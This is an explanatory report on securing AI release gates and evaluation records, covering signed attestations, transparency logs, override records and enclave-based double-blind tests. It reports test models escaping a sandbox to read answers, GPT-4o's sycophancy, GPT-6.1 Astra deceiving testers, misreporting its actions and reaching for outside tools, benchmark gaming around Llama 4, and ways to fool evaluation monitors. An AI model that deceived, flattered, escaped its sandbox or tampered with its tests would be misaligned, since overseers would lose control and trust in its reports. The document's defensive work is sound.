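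The models read answers, but there is no sign that they changed any. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI had cut the test environment off from the internet, except for an internal service for installing software packages, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service. The part of a gate that fetches other people's software is often its weakest point.

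None of these incidents is known to involve an attacker changing a model's release threshold. A lack of public cases would be only mildly reassuring, because lowering a threshold doesn't crash anything or expose customer data, and outsiders rarely know what the threshold was supposed to be.

### Taking the rule out of the model team's hands

Separation of duties, a term used in security and accounting, means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. For a release gate, it means that the people who build a candidate model don't control the rule that determines whether it passes.

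The developer should start by moving the pass rule, the baseline and the pipeline's own code to a separate repository that the model team can read but not change. The gate should load the rule from there and ignore any copy in the proposal. It should request an exact version by its hash, so that a change on the server can't take effect unnoticed. This slows the model team somewhat, since even fixing a typo in a test now involves another team.

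Someone outside the model team should then approve every change to that repository. The approver's bonus or promotion shouldn't depend on the release, and they need to know enough to see why cutting a weight to 0.3 matters. If the author edits the proposal after approval, the approval should lapse. AI agents now write much of this code, and a second agent working for the same team shouldn't count as an independent approver. The company also has to restrict administrators, who can often switch these protections off. A separate approver doesn't help if both people agree to cheat, but one of them would have to persuade the other.

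Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. When a job starts, it requests a signed statement from the code host identifying its repository and pipeline. The service the job needs to access checks this statement and issues a credential that expires within minutes. PyPI's system, which LiteLLM adopted, works this way. Someone who finds the credential in a build log after it expires can't use it. Malicious code running inside the job can use it before then, so a test job's credential should allow it to submit results but not to promote a model.

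Pinning means naming the exact version of every outside component. Red Hat's sample pipeline installs the newest version of EvalHub's command-line tool and refers to GitHub's own actions by version label. That is normal in a tutorial, but the tj-actions attackers showed that a label can suddenly start pointing to different code. A full hash always refers to the same code, so pipelines that had pinned a clean version of tj-actions by its hash kept running that version.

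Pinning has two weaknesses. A pinned action may call another action by its label, so the developer has to check what each component loads. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place until someone reviews and installs the update, so a neglected pipeline can become less safe over time.

### Fixing the rule before the results

A separate team can still choose a bad rule for honest reasons if it sees the results first. Suppose the candidate's true accuracy is 83% in all ten categories, so none is a weak spot. One category will still score lowest by chance, at about 77 out of 100 on average. Somebody finds a few confusing questions in it and suggests leaving that category out. The questions may really be confusing, but if the team is willing to drop whichever category scored worst, the candidate's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 14%.

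Committing to the rule in advance prevents this. Besides the pass mark, the rule should list the questions, weights, baseline, number of runs and permitted retries, and state what happens to crashes, faulty questions and inconclusive scores. Before the first test begins, the team computes a hash of the full written rule and gives it to someone outside the team, who records the date. Anyone with a copy of the rule can then recompute the hash and confirm that the rule has not changed.

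The outside record is necessary because a hash contains no date. The record should accept only one rule for each release. Otherwise, a developer could register five rules with different pass marks and later present the most convenient one. It should also include every attempt, because EvalHub has an option to permanently delete an evaluation job.

Some companies want to make such commitments even earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement is looser than a numerical pass rule, but developers would have to write down their argument about acceptable risk before a finished model exists and a launch date adds pressure.

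### Recalculating the verdict at promotion

A committed rule is useless if the pipeline can report a pass without applying it. The job of promoting models should therefore belong to a separate service, which does its own arithmetic:

1. The harness sends the candidate's hash and all 1,000 individual results, with no verdict.
2. The service loads the committed rule and checks the rule's hash.
3. It confirms that there is one result for every question and counts missing results as wrong answers.
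4. It calculates the score and applies the rule.
5. If the candidate passes, the service moves the production label to the weights with that hash.

Only this service should have permission to move the label. If a developer then marked the evaluation as optional, the pipeline would continue, but the service would still count 830 correct answers and would not move the label. Removing the safety questions would leave 100 results missing, and the score would fall to about 774.

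The service can't detect false results. It needs signed results, because otherwise someone could fabricate 1,000 answers that pass. It will also accept a candidate's score even if the candidate has corrupted the scorer that produced it. An administrator of the service could also rewrite its code, so that code needs the same outside approval as the rule.

Two regular checks help catch rule changes and bypasses that other controls miss. The company can compare the live model's hash with the list of approved hashes every day, which would reveal a model that somebody promoted by hand. It can also submit a candidate that is known to fail in a rehearsal. If the service promotes that candidate, part of the gate has stopped working, and the company learns this before a bad release.

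### Good reasons to change a threshold

A gate that nobody can change would also be unsafe. A judge upgrade may require a higher pass mark, as in the earlier example where 85% became 86.8%. Reviewers may discover that some reference answers are wrong. The old tests may not cover a new kind of misuse, or a slightly weaker candidate may fix a security flaw in the live model.

OpenAI faced a change of this kind in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting an outdated safety rulebook after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. It tightened controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company by then had preliminary evidence that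 an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold for "Critical" cyber capability.

OpenAI was rewriting its rules when it already knew a good deal about a model they would apply to, which advance commitment is meant to prevent. Still, keeping the old rules just because they came first would have made little sense. The reported changes to sandboxing, network access and permissions also made the controls stricter, so there is less reason to suspect that the company was trying to make a release easier.

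One workable policy is to let a stricter rule take effect at once but apply a more lenient one only from the next candidate onwards. If the team can't wait, it should leave the rule alone and ask for an override, a decision to release one candidate despite its result. An override is more transparent than a lowered threshold because the failure stays on the record, and it doesn't make the test easier for every later model.

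### Two release decisions at OpenAI

People can also make the opposite mistake of giving a pass too much weight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

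OpenAI had run automated tests, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. It had also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, which it informally called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update, but some of the experienced staff felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

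OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. A gate has to allow emergency repairs like this. Going back to a version that has already passed shouldn't need a new evaluation, but anyone who skips the gate in an emergency to make other changes should have to get them tested soon afterwards.

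In this case, none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, so the model was released without anyone ignoring a failed test or lowering a threshold. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was following the results of the automated tests and the user trial over the judgment of the human testers.

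That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If every vague doubt stopped a release, many good updates would never come out. But a doubt shared by several experienced testers is a reason to look for a problem the tests don't measure, and more good scores on those tests can't rule one out. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or impressionistic.

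By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its procedures. For GPT-6 Astra, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even before staff began to use it. Alignment evaluations test whether a model does what people intend. Later that month, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

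The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) gives more detail from the same report. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had or hadn't done. It continued tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to reach outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

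The wording suggests that the model failed narrowly, which is when an override is most tempting. With its annual developer conference about to begin, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find the result good enough. Its decision fits its 2025 promise, since deception was now a reason to stop a launch. But unlike in the earlier case, the tests had found the problem, so managers didn't have to choose between good scores and a colleague's unease. The GPT-6.1 Astra case therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would now treat a model that passes every test but still worries the people who have used it.

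The published accounts give no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether a program blocked the model or a group of people weighed the evidence. The decision probably rested at least partly on judgement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. Audits and monitoring can reveal a single alarming incident, and a weighted average can't determine how much that incident should count.

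### What an override should record

Since some overrides are reasonable, the gate needs an official way to make them. Without one, people under pressure will edit the threshold or use a back door, and nobody will be able to find the decision later. The promotion service should accept an override only as a complete record. Here is one for a different candidate in the example gate, which scored 838:

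| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and rule | Hashes of the candidate and the committed pass rule |
| Failed condition | 838 correct answers, with 850 needed |
| Reason | Reviewers found 20 wrong reference answers; the corrected score is 852 |
| Names | The model lead who asked and the safety lead who approved |
| Limits | At most 5% of users |
| Expiry date | 14 days after release |

Another person must be able to check the reason. In this example, the reviewers went through all 1,000 questions without knowing how the candidate had answered them. Their corrections gave the candidate 17 more correct answers and took away 3. If the model team had looked only at the questions its candidate got wrong, it would have found the 17 and missed the 3, and the corrected score would have been 855. The candidate passes either way here, but in a closer case, checking only its wrong answers could change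 the result.

Naming the person who asks and the person who approves makes both responsible for the decision. If the record were signed by "the release team", everyone could assume that somebody else had checked the evidence. The two people should come from different teams, as they do for a change to the rule.

The expiry date stops a temporary exception from becoming the new standard. After 14 days, the service should automatically restore the previous model unless the candidate has since passed a test with corrected answers and new questions. An email reminder wouldn't be enough, because by then people are used to the candidate and removing it feels riskier than keeping it. If the previous model has a serious security flaw, restoring it could do harm, so the record should name a safe fallback instead.

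The company should also count its overrides. If one in twenty releases needs an override, the cause may be ordinary faults in the tests. If half of all releases need one, either the pass mark is wrong or nobody takes it seriously, and the people responsible for the rule should review it before the next candidate arrives.

Testers can also use the same form to hold back a model that has passed. A tester would give a reason, sign it and set an end date for the hold. The end date keeps one person's taste from blocking a release forever, and the delay gives others time to turn an impression into a test. A one-week hold on the GPT-4o update would have given OpenAI's testers time to work out what felt off and write questions to measure it.

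## Signed records that tie a score to a model

The promotion service in the example gate computes the verdict itself, but it can't verify where the 1,000 results came from. They may come from a genuine test of a different model. This can happen without dishonesty. Engineers sometimes upload the wrong file, and developers often change a model between the test and the release. They compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, rewrite its standing instructions or reduce the time it spends reasoning.

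Near the pass mark, a small drop in accuracy can greatly reduce a model's chance of passing. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 86%, which gives it an 83% chance of passing, and compression lowers its accuracy to 84%. If the developer tests the full-size model and ships the compressed one, users get a model that would have had only a 21% chance of passing.

Compressing a model's weights produces a different file, so the hash of the weights changes. Changing the standing instructions or the temperature doesn't change that hash if they are stored outside the weights file, as they usually are. The developer should therefore put everything that affects the answers (weights, instructions, settings and the list of tools) into one bundle, hash it and test that exact bundle.

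### The Llama 4 Maverick mismatch

The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one involved Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta published in April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick on LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. That score ranked second, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

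Meta described the tested version in its fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its policies. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tested version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in these comparisons. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it.

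A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick to top the leaderboard, and that the released version did not have this tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, says in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

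The Verge notes that Meta didn't explicitly break LMArena's rules. Singh and colleagues found that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. If the leaderboard had listed a hash of the weights behind each score, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the download and seen within minutes that they differed. But when a leaderboard reaches a model over a network, its operators can't compute the hash themselves and have to trust the one the developer gives them.

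### Tools borrowed from software security

Programmers have a similar problem when they download a program and want to know who built it and from what code. They have developed several tools for this, and each one proves something different.

The open-source project in-toto defines a standard form for attestations. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which is a list of files with their hashes, and a predicate, which is the claim about them. Another field names the type of claim so that programs can parse it. An outer envelope holds the statement and its signature. A valid in-toto attestation shows that a particular signer made a particular claim about particular files. The project also lets the owner of a pipeline specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one.

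SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how trustworthy the record of how a program was made is. The first three columns of the table follow SLSA's Build track. The last column is a rough translation for a release gate, because SLSA's levels cover building software, not testing models.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | Equivalent for a release gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build | Against mistakes | The team writes down what it tested |
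| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Against tampering after the build | A separate service runs the test and signs the results |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Against tampering during the build | The test job can't reach the signing key or change the record |

Version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, which SLSA (2025) describes as covering much more thoroughly the requirements that an early draft only mentioned briefly. These levels matter for a gate because even a perfectly documented build of a harness doesn't help if someone has inserted malicious code into its source.

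Sigstore makes signing easier by using short-lived credentials, like those PyPI gives to pipelines. The signer discards the key after signing the file, and anyone who later checks the signature learns which account or pipeline signed it. Someone who takes over the pipeline can still obtain valid signatures.

Sigstore also records signatures in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but can't quietly edit. The log uses a Merkle tree. Each record has a hash, and the log combines the hashes in pairs:

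parent = Hash(left ‖ right)

where ‖ means joining the two hashes end to end. It combines the results in pairs again, and so on, until one hash is left at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash, so anyone who saved an earlier copy of it can catch the change. To prove that a record is in a log of a million entries, the log needs to supply only about 20 hashes. The log shows that a record existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. It works only if people keep and compare the top hashes, because a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people.

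Model signing applies the same methods to weights. A large model usually comes as many files, so the publisher hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. The user can then check that no file is missing or altered. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that also runs SLSA, has a project for this.

These tools are now easy to get. GitHub's *actions/attest* is a ready-made pipeline step that produces an in-toto attestation and signs it through Sigstore, and in-toto has libraries for Go, Python, Rust and Java. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports that SLSA was gaining ground among software vendors by early 2025 and that a few people had begun to use it for fine-tuning models. Signed evaluation results are much rarer.

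### Following a model from data to release

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, extends these records to every stage from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. It is designed to work even if the companies that make, host and train models are all dishonest and work together. It does depend on the honesty of the service that keeps the records and the people who check them.

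Each step in the pipeline works in the same way:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes everything that enters the step and has it checked against earlier records.
2. The step runs in a protected environment on the machine's processor, which makes it harder for the machine's operator to interfere.
3. The client hashes everything that comes out and signs a record of what happened.
4. The new record includes the hash of the record for each input, and goes into a transparency log.

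Each record contains the hashes of earlier ones, so the records form a chain. Someone checking a finished model can follow the chain back through fine-tuning to the original data, as far as their policy requires. If a developer compressed a model after its evaluation, the chain would include a step between the tested weights and the shipped ones. The checker could then refuse the model or ask for a new test.

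Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, and storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary. BERT is tiny by current standards, Atlas had only limited support for the graphics processors that do most of the computation in training a large model, and neither case study tested a release gate.

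### Why a signed file is no evidence for a score

Suppose a developer signs a model's weights and also signs a report that gives its score as 861 out of 1,000. Both signatures are valid even if nobody ran the test and the developer made up the score.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that in-toto and Sigstore tie a released file to the process that built it, but don't tie a numerical result to the computation that produced it. An in-toto predicate can contain almost anything, including a score, but the format doesn't check where the score came from.

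Readers can tell little from the numbers alone about whether results are real. Keita and Homan demonstrate this by printing two tables of results, both invented, and asking which one is real. Publishing the code gives only limited assurance. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from security conferences, in which 40% came with code or other materials, and fewer than half of those worked. Even working code shows only that it can produce results of this kind, not that it produced the reported ones. Experiment-tracking software keeps detailed logs, but the researcher decides what to log and can edit the logs before sharing them.

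Their remedy is a property they call experiment nonrepudiation. A result has it if a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to a specific run of a program, and the author can't alter or deny that record afterwards. A system that provides it has to meet six requirements:

- The observer that makes the record doesn't change the computation.
- It never reads the data, so companies can use it with confidential datasets.
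- It links the reported numbers to a particular run, including signs of real work such as processor and memory use.
- Any later change to the record invalidates the signature.
- The author doesn't hold the signing key.
- Anyone can check the record without having to trust the author.

Formally, an attestation is a pair A = (R, σ). R is the observer's record of the run, and σ is the signature on its hash, Sign(Hash(R)). For any attacker the system covers who produces a false pair (R*, σ*), the requirement is

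Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the chance of forging a signature and ε₂ the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero with current methods, so a changed record will almost certainly fail the check. But the formula takes R to be whatever the observer recorded. An attacker who fools the observer gets a valid signature on a false record and never has to break the inequality.

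### K-Veritas and its limits

Keita and Homan built a working version called K-Veritas. The researcher adds a short prefix to the usual command, and the program monitors the run from outside. It saves what the experiment prints, extracts the scores, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples the machine's activity. At the end, it computes one hash over the whole session and sends it to a separate service, which signs it. The service also records every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the report shows how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept.

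For AI agents, K-Veritas keeps a list of actions in which each entry depends on the one before:

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)

Here eⱼ is the record of action j and ℓⱼ is its link in the chain. Deleting or moving a record changes every later link, including the last one, which the service signs. The program writes each record before the action takes effect, so an agent can't act without leaving one. This would help a gate that tests agents, because reviewers need a transcript that the agent can't alter.

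K-Veritas has had little use so far, with 43 public records in October 2026. One record covers a five-minute evaluation of a small language model, during which the machine's activity looked like one genuine computation, according to the report. Another evaluation lasted 1.8 seconds, which was too short to judge, according to its report. Many release gates would also be hard to judge, because the harness sends its questions to a model on other machines, and the computer running the harness does very little work whether or not the answers are real.

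Keita and Homan acknowledge that the system has gaps. Someone who controls the operating system can feed the observer false readings, as can a virtual machine or altered firmware that misreports its hardware. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign anything. Researchers can also keep unsuccessful runs out of the records by doing them without the observer. Keita and Homan hope that evidence signed by the hardware will close some of these gaps.

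They argue that the system still makes cheating harder, because a cheater would have to run a real computation or break into the operating system instead of editing a text file. That may be too optimistic. The signing service receives only a hash, so it can't check the figures behind it and depends on a program that runs on the researcher's own machine. A researcher might be able to cheat with a modified copy of that program, unless the service can tell it from the genuine one.

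Requiring a real computation also does little to prevent cheating at a release gate, because the developer has to run the test anyway. An insider could run the full test but change one line of the harness so that it adds 20 to the total. K-Veritas would record the false total and the hash of the altered code. Someone would detect the change only by comparing that hash with the hash of the approved harness.

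Newer evaluation tools don't always sign their results. The Evaluation Context Protocol, published in August 2026, gives agents built with different software a common way to report their answers and actions to a test, and it can stop a pipeline when a test fails. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) acknowledge in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* that its reports are unsigned files that anyone who handles them could edit. One of its commands reads old reports to look for falling scores, so someone could hide a decline by editing an old report.

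Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add signatures, along with hashes of the test definition, the agent version and the model identifiers. A hash of an identifier proves less than a hash of the weights, because a provider can put a different model behind the same name. They also plan a sealed mode in which the development team can't read the expected answers but the testing software can still check results against them.

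### An attestation for the example gate

A useful attestation has to cover everything that could change the result. Here is one for a candidate that scored 861, under a pass rule that allows one scored run and one retry after a technical fault:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the release bundle: compressed weights, standing instructions, settings and tools |
| Questions | Hash of the set of 1,000 questions and reference answers |
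| Harness | Hash of its code and of the software environment |
| Judge | Hash of its weights, prompt, settings and the code that reads its verdicts |
| Pass rule | Hash of the rule committed before the test |
| Runs | Two: run 1 stopped by a network fault after 312 questions, before any grading; run 2 complete |
| Results | 861 correct; hash of the file with all 1,000 answers and grades |
| Time | Start and end of each run |
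| Previous record | Hash of the gate's last attestation |
| Signer | The evaluation service, which the model team doesn't control |

The promotion service decides for itself whether a model passes, so the record doesn't include a pass or a fail. The record's hash of the question file doesn't reveal the questions, because nobody can reconstruct 1,000 unknown questions from a hash. If the judge is a hosted model, the developer can't hash its weights and should record its dated version and its scores on the anchor set instead.

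The evaluation service should compute the model's hash from the files it loads for the test. If the model team instead types the hash into a form and gives the service a network address, the attestation will tie the score to the typed hash, which may not match the model tested.

When the developer asks to promote the candidate, the promotion service checks the record in this order:

1. The signature is valid, and the signer is the evaluation service.
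2. The record is in the transparency log.
3. The hashes of the questions, harness, judge and pass rule match the versions now approved.
4. The run numbers have no gaps, and the rule allows that number of runs.
5. The results file matches its hash and contains 1,000 results, of which 861 are correct. The service then applies the rule.
6. The bundle about to go live has the same hash as the one in the record.

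If any check fails, the candidate is not promoted. The checks take seconds or minutes, mostly to hash the weights, so skipping them would save little time. The servers should repeat the last check whenever they load the model, because someone could replace the files after promotion.

### Five attacks on the record

Editing a score after it is signed is the easiest attack to catch. If a candidate scored 838 and someone changes the record to 861, the record's hash changes and the signature no longer verifies. Changes to the results file are also detectable, because the record contains that file's hash. But the signature doesn't protect against tampering before signing, so checking the harness's hash is as important as checking the signature.

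The sixth check fails if the tested model was swapped for another, whether a deliberate substitute, last week's weights or a compressed copy that nobody tested. It would also have caught a release like Maverick's if the company's own gate had required the two hashes to match. Users of a closed model can't repeat the check because they never receive the files.

Hiding failures is harder to prevent. Suppose a candidate scores 838, then 843, then 852, and the developer submits only the last result. If the evaluation service numbers every run and links each record to the one before, omitting the first two leaves a gap in the records. K-Veritas records a run when it ends, but a release gate should also log it at the start. Otherwise someone could cut the power to a run that was going badly without leaving a trace. To prevent unrecorded runs on the developer's own machines, the evaluation service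 also needs to hold the only copy of the questions.

Someone who steals the signing key can sign a record for a test that never took place, and that record will pass the first check. But the promotion service accepts only records in the transparency log, so the thief has to publish the forgery there, and the evaluation service can find it by comparing the log with its own list of runs. If that comparison happens once a week and promotion takes a minute, the model may already have been promoted by the time the forgery is found. The log also shows which records were there before the theft, so the company doesn't have to throw out every earlier result when it replaces the key.

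It is better to make the key hard to steal, either by using Sigstore's short-lived keys or by keeping a permanent key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. People outside the model team should control the device, and it should accept requests only from the evaluation service. An intruder who takes over that service can still have false records signed without seeing the key. Keita and Homan suggest changing keys regularly, having outsiders audit the service, and spreading the work over several independent signers. If promotion required signatures from two organisations that had each run the test, a thief would need both keys.

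The final attack is a contaminated test set, and it passes every check. The signature is genuine, the hashes match, and no run is missing. The candidate really did give 861 correct answers, but its true accuracy could be 83%, with the other 31 correct answers due to its having memorised about 180 leaked questions. A signature proves where a record came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that the score is a fair measure of the model. A chain of records like Atlas's would at least identify the exact training data, so an investigator could later search it for the test questions.

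### What readers need besides the signature

A program can check the sample attestation, but a person deciding whether to rely on the model would learn very little from it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's contribution to a series by the international network of AI measurement institutes, lists what else people need. Evaluators should explain why they ran the test, what kind of use it represents and why they chose their measure, and should report how far people checked the automated grading.

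ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. For the sample attestation's 861 out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 84% to 88%. The candidate passed the 85% mark, but its true accuracy may be below 85% because the interval includes lower values. The signed fields contain the numbers needed to calculate the interval, but few readers would do so.

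Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest prominently in the report. The attestation names the evaluation service as the signer, but an outsider may not realise that the service belongs to the company that wants to release the model. Readers can miss disclosures in small print. Meta disclosed that LMArena had tested an experimental version of Maverick, but Willison told The Verge he was kicking himself for missing the small print.

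ISED also recommends withholding some material, including questions about weapons, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and a large share of any test set that could end up in training data. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. Hashes make this secrecy easier to accept. If a developer publishes the hash of its question set on the day of the test, it can show the questions to a government institute a year later, and the institute can confirm that they haven't changed.

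## Testing inside secure hardware

A developer can sign its own test results, but outsiders may put more trust in a test that the developer didn't write and has never seen. To run such a test on a closed model, an outside evaluator has usually had two options. It can send its questions to the developer's servers, where they may end up in the training data for a later model. Or it can ask for a copy of the weights, which few developers will hand over because a leak could expose their most valuable asset. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that earlier work concentrated on protecting the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's, and that this neglect makes it harder to trust the evaluator's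 independence or its results.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected environment that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove what software it runs. The developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the results come out, so neither side sees the other's material.

### How an enclave proves what it runs

The chip's manufacturer builds a different secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from this secret, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who don't trust each other can use this:

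1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. Together, these hashes are called the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys for the session.
3. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and the session's public key.
4. Each party checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and looks for its own number, which shows that nobody has reused an old report.
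5. If everything matches, the party encrypts its files with the session key and sends them in.

The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave stops. A technician who copies the memory should get only unreadable data. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which Intel's TDX technology protects the main processor's memory, and NVIDIA's technology encrypts the connection to the GPU and any connections between GPUs. The GPU releases its keys only after the signed reports pass their checks.

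A measurement shows that the enclave is running a fixed piece of software, but not what that software does. Reproducible builds solve this because the developers publish the source code and a build process that always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild it, compute the hash and compare it with the measurement. An evaluator without the skill to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild, and one honest rebuilder who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

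Somebody still has to read the source code, because an enclave will accurately measure a rigged harness and sign its false score. The software must also block remote logins, or an administrator could connect after the check and change the program. Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the chip's firmware, which is the lowest layer, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

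In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model in the Gemini family. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two organisations tested the model separately. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

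In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They tested the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The test ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with their enclave features switched on. The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out has seven steps:

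1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both parties ask for the signed measurement and check it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
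5. Both upload their real files and code, with secret parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The sixth step requires a reviewer to approve code that is blacked out. PySyft makes this possible with a list of permitted functions. The hidden code may call ordinary mathematical operations from public software libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, but nothing that opens a network connection. Because the enclave enforces the list, the evaluator can be fairly sure that the hidden code won't send the evaluator's questions anywhere, even without knowing exactly what the code calculates.

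The developer also has to worry that the evaluator's hidden code could leak information about the model through the results. A score out of 1,000, if it is the only output, can carry about 10 bits of information, far too little to leak weights that fill many gigabytes. If the evaluator also gets the model's full answers, as AVERI did, it learns about as much as any customer who asks the same questions.

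Trask and colleagues show that two organisations can complete such a test, but they report no safety score for Gemini. They also acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design in several ways. The team couldn't rewrite Gemini's software to use only public libraries, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all of the software or confine it to the permitted functions. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the finished builds because they require Google's private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

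These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation in the pilot, while some of the model's software remained hidden. Trask and colleagues say the enclave's guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. There is no sign that Google misused its position, but AVERI had to trust it in more ways than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. An evaluator could rely less on the developer by renting the machine from another cloud company and verifying the attestation report itself.

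Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was people's time, especially for legal agreements and code review. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA post. The largest models would also need many connected machines instead of one GPU, and the team leaves that setup for later work.

One speculative proposal is that enclaves could help contain a model that tampers with its own test, because the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, since the hash covers the software loaded at launch, and a model could later exploit a flaw in the harness without changing the hash. A separate scorer would still be necessary.

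### Linking an audit to the model people use

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a three-stage system for showing users that the model they are using was audited. In the first stage, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. In the second, the developer and the auditor load the model and the test into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the signed score in a transparency log. In the third, the developer serves the model from an enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

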